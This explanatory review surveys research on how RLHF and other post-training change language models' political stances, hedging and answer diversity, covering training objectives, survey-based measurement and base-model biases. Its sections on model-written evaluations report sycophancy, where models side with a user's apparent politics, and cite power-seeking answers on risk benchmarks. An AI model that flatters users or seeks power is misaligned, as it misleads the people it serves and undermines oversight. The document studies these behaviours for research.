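# Measured changes in hedging and political opinion after RLHF

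## How base models and tuned models are compared on political questions

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Developers first train the model to predict text, using trillions of tokens of mostly web text, which produces a base model. They then use post-training, a series of shorter stages, to turn the base model into a tuned model, an assistant that can answer questions and follow instructions.

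Since 2022, researchers have put political questions to the base and tuned versions of the same model and measured changes in which side the answers favour, how often they hedge, and how much they vary between attempts. Many attribute the changes to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known part of post-training. The comparison is possible only when a developer publishes both versions. The companies behind the strongest commercial assistants do not release their base models, as Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emulate or Estimate?*, so most of the evidence comes from open families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Olmo.

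### The stages of training

A base model treats a question as text to continue. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, with answers written by hired contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

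Preference training, the next stage, uses comparisons between answers. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF in the strict sense. They had contractors rank several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then had the SFT model answer 31,000 further prompts and used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train it to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

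Many recent models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The reward depends on a test, such as whether the code runs or the final answer matches the reference, rather than on anyone's preferences. Tam (2026) notes in *The Neutral Mask* that developers train current reasoning models this way. The Allen Institute for AI used the full sequence for Olmo 3, with DPO, a simpler form of preference training, as the middle stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published a copy of the model from the end of every stage, so anyone can ask it the same political question after SFT, after preference training and after the final stage.

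Two details of Olmo 3's training complicate a comparison between a raw model and one shaped by human raters. Its developers deliberately mixed instruction data into the later part of base training, so even the base model has seen some assistant-like text. Human raters also played little part in the preference stage. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the preference pairs were made by a rule of thumb that prefers a large Qwen model's answer over a very small Qwen model's answer. If those pairs teach the model to prefer neutral answers, that preference comes from a difference between two Qwen models, not from human raters.

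### What preference training optimises

The standard RLHF objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to choose the model π that maximises

E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is π's answer to it, and r is the reward model's score. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. This term alone doesn't reward variety, so the best policy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model π₀. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that π₀ would rarely have given. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the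 model where the reward model is still accurate and preserves diversity.

The starting model in this formula is the SFT model, not the base model. If SFT has already narrowed the range of political answers, nothing in the objective restores the base model's wider range.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how a mild preference can become a near-universal habit. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

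π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the SFT model gives one-sided and two-sided answers equally often, and that the reward model scores the two-sided answer 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption linking scores to choices, this gap means that raters prefer the two-sided answer 62% of the time. The optimal model also gives that answer 62% of the time when β is 1, but 99.3% of the time when β is 0.1. Real training may stop short of the optimum, but a small β pushes the model toward almost always giving the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer.

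Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turn the solution around, so that the reward appears as β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs:

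−log σ( s(preferred) − s(rejected) ), where s(y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training on this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the starting model and the rejected answer less likely, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

Researchers use these terms much more loosely than these definitions suggest. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use "human feedback-tuned" for all models that developers adapted by supervised or reinforcement learning. Others use "RLHF" for all training after text prediction, even for models like Llama 3.1, whose tuning involved no reinforcement learning. A finding that "RLHF" changed a model's politics therefore often comes from comparing a base model with a finished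 assistant. The difference may also reflect SFT, the choice of training data and the developer's own rules about political answers.

### Hedging, stance and spread

"Hedging" covers at least three behaviours. An uncertainty marker is a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure". A two-sided answer sets out several positions and commits to none. A refusal openly declines to take a position or respond. One behaviour can easily occur without the others. For example, "We should probably admit more people" contains an uncertainty marker but still takes a side, and a two-sided answer can list what supporters and opponents argue without using any uncertainty markers.

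In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten tuned models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then read 100 of the replies that didn't pick any of the four answers. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, usually because it was an AI, but only 6 were refusals to answer. In 63 the model argued both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side, with or without a disclaimer. A program that searched for "As an AI" would have counted nearly all of these replies as refusals.

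Researchers also classify answers differently. Timoneda counts a two-sided answer as a refusal unless the model endorses the balance as its own view, reasoning that declining to judge is not the same as being a moderate. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers into support, neutral and oppose, with no category for refusals, so a refusal would most naturally be classed as neutral. The same answers can therefore produce a high refusal rate in the first study and a high neutral rate in the second.

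For the opinions themselves, it is worth measuring both the average stance (the balance of support and opposition across many answers) and the spread (how widely the answers to one question vary). The average alone can be very misleading. Timoneda describes three assistants that would all score 5 on a ten-point abortion scale: one that always refuses to answer (if refusals count as the midpoint), one that always gives a balanced answer, and one that gives liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative users.

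The usual measure of spread is entropy, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all answer categories, where p is the share of answers in each category. Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and highest when the answers are split evenly across the categories. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides entropy by its maximum, so that a perfectly even split scores 1 whatever the number of options.

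The word "uniform" is ambiguous here because people use it for both ends of this scale. In everyday English, uniform answers are identical. That would describe the OpenAI model for which Santurkar and colleagues report more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, an entropy near zero. In statistics, a uniform distribution is an even one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use this sense when they find that base models are close to "uniformly random", with entropy near its maximum, after averaging over every order of the options.

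Comparing a model with the public, or with its own earlier version, requires a measure of the distance between two distributions of answers. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each option's share, which equals the proportion of answers that would have to move for the distributions to match. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far those answers would have to move. Santurkar and colleagues explain why this matters for surveys with ordered answers. If everyone in the population says "a great deal", total variation distance is the same for a model that always says "a fair amount" and one that always says "not at all". On a four-point scale, Wasserstein distance places the first model one step from the population and the second three steps away.

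### Three ways of eliciting an opinion

The quickest method measures a model's opinions from its next-token probabilities instead of its written answers. Santurkar and colleagues give the model a survey question with lettered options, record the probability that the next token is each letter, and rescale these probabilities to add up to one, leaving out the option to refuse. This produces a distribution over the answers in a single pass and works on both base and tuned models. But the probabilities change with the order of the options, and users never see them. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared them with the written answers of six tuned models. The most probable letter disagreed with the written answer 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% of the time for the largest. The smallest model's rate was high partly because it often refused in words,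 so letter probabilities can attribute an opinion to a model that would decline to give one.

In forced choice, the model answers in text but must pick one of the listed options. Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of 12 earlier studies with the Political Compass Test had used this format. When they removed the requirement to pick an option, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked one, and even the most compliant model, from Mistral, failed to do so about a quarter of the time. The requirement does work on some models. With it in place, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least four in five propositions, but those answers were not very stable. Across ten rewordings that kept the question's meaning, it both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62 propositions. Forced choice also cannot measure two-sided answers, because it does not allow them.

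The third method collects free text and has another model grade it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues generate five answers to each of 550 questions and ask GPT-4o how probable it is that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert and colleagues collect 100 answers per question and have a judge model match each to a survey option. This method comes closest to ordinary use and can register hedging, but the grading model adds a second source of error. Two members of the *Value Drifts* team agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of a sample of 100, while the judge in *Emulate or Estimate?* matched a human annotator on only 74% of a sample of 200.

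Results from sampled text also depend on the temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most probable wording. Röttger and colleagues set it to zero, which makes answers repeatable and so leaves no variation to measure. Bhatia and colleagues used 0.7, and Grief-Albert and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for tuned models to encourage variety. Measures of spread from different papers are not directly comparable unless the temperatures match.

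### Why a base model needs a different question

Researchers can instruct a tuned model to answer a question, but they have to write a base model's prompt so that an answer is the likely continuation. Grief-Albert and colleagues give base models an interview transcript that breaks off just before the participant replies. They explicitly instruct tuned models to play a survey participant and, when no particular group is specified, to reflect the full range of American opinion. Bhatia and colleagues only add "Response:" after the question for base models. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ask eleven models to rate people, such as job applicants and prospective tenants, described in short sketches. They put the request for a bare number in the text itself for base models and in a separate system prompt for tuned ones.

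Weeber and colleagues found that base models gave far more invalid replies than tuned models, often by rambling past the requested format or listing several options in a row. The few invalid replies from tuned models included open refusals, for example to make a hiring decision. In the interview set-up of Grief-Albert and colleagues, the judge could use between 79% and 87% of base-model answers on average. Researchers discard the unusable answers, and nobody knows whether those would have leaned the same way as the usable ones.

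A difference between a base model's answers and a tuned model's answers mixes the effect of training with the effect of a changed prompt. A base model that completes an interview a hundred times is also in effect inventing a hundred participants, while a tuned model asked for its view answers a hundred times as the same assistant. That alone should reduce the spread of answers somewhat. Comparing an SFT model with the same model after preference training isolates the effect of training much better, because both accept the same prompt in the same format. These comparisons also bear most directly on RLHF and DPO.

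### An invented example

Suppose a researcher asks a base model 100 times whether the country should admit more immigrants, and then asks two tuned versions of it the same question. All the numbers below are invented. Support counts as +1, opposition as −1 and a two-sided answer as 0. Refusals count towards the refusal rate but not towards the stance, the entropy or the distances.

| | Base model | Tuned, balanced | Tuned, one-sided |
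|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 40 | 2 | 76 |
| Two-sided | 16 | 76 | 2 |
| Oppose | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Refusal rate | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Two-sided rate | 16% | 76% | 2% |
| Average stance | 0 | 0 | +0.925 |
| Entropy (bits, maximum 1.58) | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Total variation distance from base | – | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Wasserstein distance from base | – | 0.78 | 0.925 |

Excluding refusals leaves 96 answers from the base model, of which 41.7% support, 41.7% oppose and 16.7% are two-sided. The average stance is (40 − 40) / 96, or zero. The entropy is 2 × 0.417 × 1.263 + 0.167 × 2.585, or 1.48 bits, close to the maximum for three categories. The balanced model has 80 answers left, 95% of them two-sided. Its average is (2 − 2) / 80, again zero, but its entropy is only 0.34 bits. The average alone would show no change from tuning, even though the share of answers that take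 a side on immigration fell from 83% to 5%.

The one-sided model has lost exactly as much spread as the balanced version, and its average has moved nearly as far as it can go. It is closer to the base model than the balanced version is when measured by total variation, because fewer answers had to change category, but further away when measured by Wasserstein distance, because many of those answers crossed the whole scale from opposition to support.

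The counting rules matter as much as the formulas. Under Timoneda's definition, the balanced model's refusal rate is 96% rather than 20% if none of the two-sided answers presents balance as the model's own view. In a forced-choice test, those 96 answers would each have to take a side. If a slight tilt turned them all into "support", the average stance would jump from 0 to +0.96 with no change in the model. Tam suggests that a similar effect may explain why questionnaires find a left-wing lean in models that write balanced prose when they can answer freely.

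## The first survey comparisons, 2022 and 2023

The first two large comparisons were published in December 2022 and March 2023. The first, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, the data company Surge AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked models' agreement with political statements as RLHF went on. In the second, Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with the American public. Both teams found that models tuned on human feedback leaned further left. Perez and colleagues came much closer to isolating the effect of RLHF, while Santurkar and colleagues had real survey answers to measure the models against.

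### Political statements written by a model

A single question about communism or gun control reveals little about a model, because a slight rewording can reverse the answer. Writing hundreds of questions by hand is slow, and the writers may favor one side. Perez and colleagues had a language model write them instead, as the essayist Scott Alexander explains in *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* (2023).

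The model wrote statements that a person with a given outlook, such as a political liberal, would agree with. Each statement came with an estimate of how likely that person was to answer yes. For "Climate change is real and a significant problem", the estimate for a liberal was about 96.4%. People who checked a sample of these labels overwhelmingly agreed with them. The team made separate sets for conservatives and for many religious and moral outlooks.

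A model's liberalism score therefore measures its agreement with things that liberals tend to say. It doesn't show that the model would call itself a liberal. Because conservatism has its own set of statements, a model's liberalism and conservatism scores can both rise at the same time.

A 2024 audit, *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, gives some reason to doubt the quality of questions made this way. It examined 24,500 questions from another part of the same collection, about power-seeking and other risky tendencies in AI systems. People had written about a third of them, which allowed a comparison with the model-written ones. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The gap averaged 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5 across all 16 categories. A grading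 model gave the human-written questions an average score of 7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for the model-written ones, so the human-written questions weren't clearly better.

The audit didn't cover the political statements. If they have similar faults, a model's rate of agreement with them (60% rather than 40%, say) means little by itself. Changes in agreement between versions of a model are safer to interpret, because every version answers the same statements.

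### What changed with more RLHF

Anthropic tested models of seven sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, after different amounts of RLHF. Testing at several points in one RLHF run gives stronger evidence than a single comparison between a base model and a finished assistant, because most things other than the number of training steps stay fixed.

A steady rise in agreement suggests that continued training is still changing the model's answers. If RLHF only taught the model to answer in the requested format, agreement should jump early and then level off. More RLHF does not change every measure, however. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), more RLHF steps generally reduced bias on a test of social stereotypes and in an experiment on discrimination against Black students, but made almost no difference on Winogender, a test of gender bias.

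The meaning of these results depends on what the model was before any RLHF steps. Anthropic had earlier started RLHF from a model trained to imitate how it behaved when given a long prompt of polite, helpful conversations, a technique called context distillation. If Perez and colleagues had done the same, their "zero steps" model would already have been an assistant of sorts. A reader raised this possibility in the discussion of *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post. The poster had already asked Perez, who replied that the paper used no context distillation, either before RLHF or anywhere else. Because RLHF began directly from a base model, with no supervised stage in between, the change from zero steps to many is an effect of RLHF in the strict sense.

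Alexander points out, however, that Anthropic rewarded these models only for helpfulness and left out the usual harmlessness training. Commercial assistants normally get both, and harmlessness training is the more likely source of refusals and careful neutrality on political subjects. These results therefore can't show how RLHF affects hedging in a finished product.

With more RLHF, the models agreed more with both liberal and conservative statements. Agreement with the liberal statements rose more, so the net shift was to the left. Agreement also rose for nearly every other outlook the team tested, except a few of the most offensive. For example, the models agreed more with both Christianity and atheism, and with both utilitarianism and rival ethical theories.

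Perez and colleagues suspected that sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, explained why training for helpfulness made models agree with both sides. They generated 5,000 biographies of liberals and 5,000 of conservatives and attached political questions to them. One asked whether the model would rather have a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more. The larger models tended to choose the answer that suited the person in the biography. But the amount of RLHF made little difference, and the tendency was already present before any RLHF. Sycophancy is therefore a weak explanation for the political result, because agreement with both sides rose with more RLHF while sycophancy barely changed.

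Even the flat result may be specific to Anthropic's models. *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* ran one of the sycophancy tests, with questions about language-processing research, on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time, or 56.7% with a prompt closer to Anthropic's wording. Perez suggested that the two analyses had used different statistics, but recalculating with Anthropic's statistic gave nearly the same result. The political curves from Anthropic's models may also not hold for other companies' models.

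A general drift towards answering yes could also raise both scores, if yes counted towards the score for most statements in each set, but it wouldn't explain why liberal agreement rose more. Alexander suggests, only as a theory, that the raters rewarded nice, helpful answers and the model learned to answer everything, including political questions, as a nice, helpful person would. This would fit some of the stranger results, such as a shift towards Eastern religions over Abrahamic ones, which the raters are unlikely to have rewarded on purpose. Testing the theory would mean changing the raters or what they reward while keeping the rest of the training the same.

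### How OpinionQA compares models with the public

Perez and colleagues could say that a model had moved left, but they had no survey data to compare its views with those of actual people. Santurkar and colleagues used questions that thousands of people had already answered. They collected 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on topics from abortion to automation, from 15 polls that Pew Research Center had run on its American Trends Panel. For one of these polls, Pew Research Center (2021) surveyed 10,221 people from July 8 to 18, 2021. For each question, the team calculated how answers divided among all respondents and within each of 60 demographic groups, using Pew's weights to correct for people who were over- or under-represented in the sample. They called the dataset OpinionQA, and other researchers have since used it to train and test models.

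The team read a model's answers from the probabilities it gave to the option letters. In their published example, the prompt tells text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, to answer as a Democrat and asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities are −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Raising e to these powers and rescaling the results to add up to one gives 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and almost nothing for the other two.

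The team then compared this distribution with the human one. For a question with N options, not counting refusal, the score is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, with neighbouring options one step apart. N − 1 is the largest distance possible, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is a perfect match. A model's representativeness is its average score over all the questions when the prompt doesn't ask it to play anyone in particular.

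The scoring also limits what the measure can show about hedging. The team counted refusals separately and placed final options such as "neither" or "about the same" in the middle of the scale. A model that moved all its probability to "neither" would score as centrist, even if it was declining to take a side.

### One question about Joe Biden

Presidential approval shows how the measure works. Santurkar and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of about 99%. According to Pew Research Center's *Biden Loses Ground With the Public on Issues* (2021), 55% of American adults approved of his performance in July 2021, as did 88% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans (counting people who lean towards each party). The table compares the Pew figures with a model at 99% approval and an imaginary neutral model that puts 50% on each answer. For simplicity, it treats everyone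 who didn't approve as disapproving.

| | Approved of Biden, July 2021 | Score of the 50% model | Score of the 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 55% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Democrats and leaners | 88% | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Republicans and leaners | 17% | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The 99% model is much closer to Democrats than the 50% model is, and much further from the public as a whole. Its answers are also more favourable to Biden than those of Democrats, about one in eight of whom didn't approve of him.

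The 50% model shows how such scores can mislead. It matches the public almost perfectly without any information about public opinion, because the public happened to be split nearly in half. It also appears to lean Republican, scoring 0.67 for Republicans and 0.62 for Democrats, only because Republicans were slightly less united against Biden than Democrats were behind him.

### What the nine models' answers looked like

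Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The base models were OpenAI's ada and davinci, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The tuned models were OpenAI's text series, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta.

None of the models represented the public's opinions well. Each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the overall population than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Tuning made OpenAI's text-davinci-003 less representative than the base model davinci.

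The base models from OpenAI and AI21 gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models gave answers closest to those of liberals and of people who were well educated, well paid and, in many cases, not religious. AI21's tuned model answered much like the base models, so tuning on human feedback doesn't always produce this shift. On religion, though, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives.

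The spread of answers changed more. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, whereas people disagree even within one party. To see which group's opinions these answers matched, the team adjusted each political group's answers mathematically so that the most common one had nearly all the weight. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers were closer to the adjusted answers of liberals and moderates than to their real ones. The team thought the model had become almost a caricature of liberals.

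Asking the models to answer as members of a particular group helped only modestly. The team tested this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models moved closer to the group they were imitating, but the improvement was about the same for every group, so a model that had matched liberals better than conservatives still did.

Refusals almost disappeared in this format, with rates as low as 1–2%, although developers encourage tuned models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. The letter probabilities probably miss some hedging, as they did with the smallest Llama 2 chat model that Wang and colleagues tested. The 99% figure for Biden is the probability of one answer letter in one prompt, and someone who asked text-davinci-003 for its opinion of Biden might have received a balanced paragraph. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge in a September 2023 policy brief that multiple-choice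 answers may not match a model's behavior in open conversation.

Letter probabilities cause a different problem for the base models. A base model with the near-even answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe would behave like the 50% model in the table, scoring well with whichever groups are most evenly divided. The team's results held when it repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and with the options in a different order, but reordering the options won't reveal this problem, because an even split stays even in any order. The base models' apparent closeness to lower-income moderates may therefore reflect how divided those people are more than it reflects the models' politics.

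### Was it RLHF?

In their policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues link the liberal lean particularly to models tuned with RLHF. But the survey results were already generally liberal for text-davinci-002, and prompts could bring it closer to liberals than any other model tested. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and model answers that raters had given 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 went through reinforcement learning against a reward model. If the letter probabilities are right, the lean didn't require RLHF, though human judgement still played a part because raters chose which model answers went into the fine-tuning data.

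The extreme concentration on one option looks more like an effect of RLHF, since the team singled out text-davinci-003 as showing it. A weak KL penalty would produce it. But the two models are not a matched pair. OpenAI has said that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so even models made by the same method may differ in their data. The comparison with davinci is weaker still, because several stages of training separate it from text-davinci-003 and the two may not share a base model.

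*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the supervised model, which it calls Davinci2 and which is most likely OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was closest to conservative respondents on a different questionnaire. This one measures how much weight people give to values such as fairness, loyalty and authority. The paper suggests that the training data may lean slightly conservative and that reinforcement learning may have corrected this in the next model, DaVinci3. If so, RLHF would account for more of the leftward shift than the Pew questions suggest. But the two questionnaires put the same model on opposite sides, so they are a weak basis for dividing the shift between training stages.

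Santurkar and colleagues also considered the raters. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly young and many had college degrees, like the groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best. Hardly any were over 65, an age group that the models represented poorly. But the base models also represented older people poorly, before any rater had seen their answers, so the choice of raters can't be the whole explanation. The resemblance in age and education also doesn't show that the contractors preferred liberal answers. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that RLHF by itself can move a model left, but it doesn't show whether the raters' politics contributed.

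Later studies confirmed the main contrast on newer models, and researchers in 2026 measured the loss of spread in answers on matched pairs of base and tuned models. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three base models sat near the political centre with mixed answers, while their tuned versions were close to strong Democrats and about as consistent as strong partisans. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), however, the starting point was not neutral. Every published stage of Olmo 3, including the base model, leaned in the same direction, and only the strength of the lean changed.

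## Whether base models hold political stances before tuning

A tuned model's left-wing answers may come from tuning, or the base model may already have leaned that way. Three studies of base models appear to conflict. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, placed base models near the political centre. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found hardly any opinion in base models' survey answers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues found that most base models leaned left, as did the text they learned from.

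Much of the conflict comes from how each team asked its questions. At least two base models, Olmo 3 and Falcon 2, probably lean left, but too weakly to show up reliably in a single multiple-choice question.

### Eleven orientation tests

Political orientation tests are questionnaires that turn a person's answers into a position on a political map or a percentage match with each party. Rozado used eleven, chosen partly by their Google search ranking. They included the Political Compass Test, the Nolan Test, the 8 Values Test, Pew's Political Typology Quiz, and the American and British editions of the party-matching quiz iSideWith. Any one test may be slanted, so a result that holds across most of them is more convincing.

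Rozado gave the tests to 24 tuned models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Llama 2. All had gone through SFT, and some had also gone through reinforcement learning. For comparison, Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Every model took every test ten times. Rozado asked each question in a new conversation and placed it between randomly chosen opening and closing phrases, such as "I select the answer:". GPT-3.5 then matched the reply to one of the test's options. If it found no match, Rozado asked again, up to ten times.

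The tuned models scored left of centre on almost every test. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to +10 on each axis, they averaged −3.7 on the economic axis (towards the left) and −4.2 on the social axis (towards the libertarian end). The main exception was the Nolan Test, where most of them scored as moderates. The base models scored close to the centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from those of picking answers at random.

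Rozado warns against treating this as evidence that tuning created the lean. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11% for the tuned models. The tuned models with the most invalid replies, such as GPT-4, were mostly refusing to answer, whereas the base models often wrote something incoherent. GPT-3.5 also graded the base models' replies less reliably. Its grades matched Rozado's own 93% of the time for tuned models, but only 56% of the time for base models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.91 for tuned models and 0.41 for base models.

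Rozado calls the results for base models suggestive but inconclusive. A model may learn a left-of-centre lean from web text but show it only after tuning teaches it to answer coherently. In that case, politically neutral tuning would still produce a model that scores left of centre.

### Why noise lands in the centre

A model that answers a political test at random can look like a very consistent moderate. If the test has 62 questions and scores each left-wing answer as −1 and each right-wing answer as +1, the model's expected average is zero. Ten attempts give 620 answers, so the standard error is 1/√620, or about 0.04, and the model's average will fall within 0.08 of zero about 95% of the time.

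Random answers can also hide a real lean. Suppose a model would choose the left-wing answer to 80% of the questions if it answered them properly, for an average of −0.6. If half of its recorded answers were random, the average would be about −0.3. If nine in ten were random, it would be about −0.06, which is within the range expected by chance.

Rozado's retry rule, which allows up to ten tries per question, makes this problem hard to see in the final scores. If each try fails 42% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will fail for only about one question in 6,000. A model that often rambles can therefore still answer nearly every question on the test.

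Rozado also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on writing that tries to reconcile left and right. It scored near the centre because its answers were moderate, whereas the base models seemed to score there because their left-wing and right-wing answers cancelled out.

Data from newer models support this reading. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which measures stances using politicians' social media posts, compared base and tuned versions of three models. The share of neutral answers rose after tuning from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Since the base models nearly always took a side, an average near zero probably doesn't mean that a base model is moderate.

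Tuning had mixed effects on the consistency of the answers. The study's agreement score rose from 56.9% to 61.7% for Llama but fell from 60.8% to 49.5% for Gemma. Qwen's score fell slightly overall but rose from 63.0% to 70.3% when neutral and unsure answers were excluded, so part of the apparent inconsistency in tuned models comes from those answers.

A model can also score near the centre by ignoring the question and choosing an option by its position. If a test has about as many left-wing as right-wing statements, always choosing "strongly disagree" will produce a balanced score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which shuffled the answer options on the Political Compass, treats scores near the centre mainly as a sign that the test has picked up little political signal.

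### How answer order can imitate an opinion

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on the order and labels of the options. They tested 43 models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, on 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey. The Census Bureau runs this survey every year to collect facts about people, such as their sex, income and health insurance, so the true distribution of answers is known and doesn't depend on political opinion.

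The team used letter probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues had, but reordered the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. "Male" might be A in one version and B in the next. The team then averaged each answer's probability over all the orders and called the result the adjusted response.

They also calculated the model's A-bias:

A-bias = (average probability of the letter A) − 1/k

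where k is the number of options. A model that responds only to the content of the answers will follow them from letter to letter, so over all the orders it will choose A exactly 1/k of the time and have an A-bias of zero.

The table shows this method applied to an invented question about whether a country should admit more or fewer immigrants. In the first three rows, the model would choose "more" 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) if the letters had no effect. The model's bias toward the letter A multiplies the odds of whichever answer is listed first.

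| Preference for "more" | Pull of the letter A | Result when "more" is A | Result when "more" is B | Average | A-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 75% | Odds × 3 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.20 |
| 75% | Odds × 100 | 99.7% | 2.9% | 51.3% | 0.48 |
| 50% | Odds × 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 0.49 |

Testing only the first order would suggest that the model in the last row overwhelmingly favours immigration, although it has no preference. Averaging over both orders corrects this mistake, but it also hides a real preference when the letter affects the answer very strongly. After averaging, the models in the last two rows look almost the same, even though one of them would favour immigration three to one if the letters had no effect.

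Every model that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested had a substantial bias towards the answer labelled A. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models. The team suspected that small models favour A because English sentences often begin with it. When they replaced the label B with I, another common first word, small models favoured I instead. Labels such as R, S and N somewhat reduced the effect of the letters, but the models then relied more on the position of the answer.

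Some more recent base models almost always choose the first option when asked political questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 200 Pew questions from OpinionQA to which Democrats and Republicans most commonly give opposing answers. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B chose the first option every time, and Qwen3 8B did so on 98% of the questions. Liu and colleagues decided that these answers could not count as preferences and excluded them from their analysis.

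### What shuffling left of the opinions

After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orderings of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to evenly split on every census question, regardless of model size. For example, nearly everyone in the census data answered no when asked whether they had given birth in the past 12 months, but the models' adjusted answers were still close to evenly split.

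Large models trained on web text very likely contain some information about how rare it is to have given birth in the past year. The lettered format probably failed to bring it out. If so, an even split on a political question is weak evidence that a base model has no political lean.

The team repeated the analysis with the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and with two international opinion survey collections. The groups that models seemed to match best were again those whose answers were most evenly divided. In the Pew data, these included all the groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to the base models. The models had seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people badly. People over 65 gave the least evenly divided answers of any age group, and widowed people gave the least evenly divided answers of any marital status.

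The tuned models' answers varied more from one census question to the next, but they were still closer to an even split than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the population's answers, but it was closer to them than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

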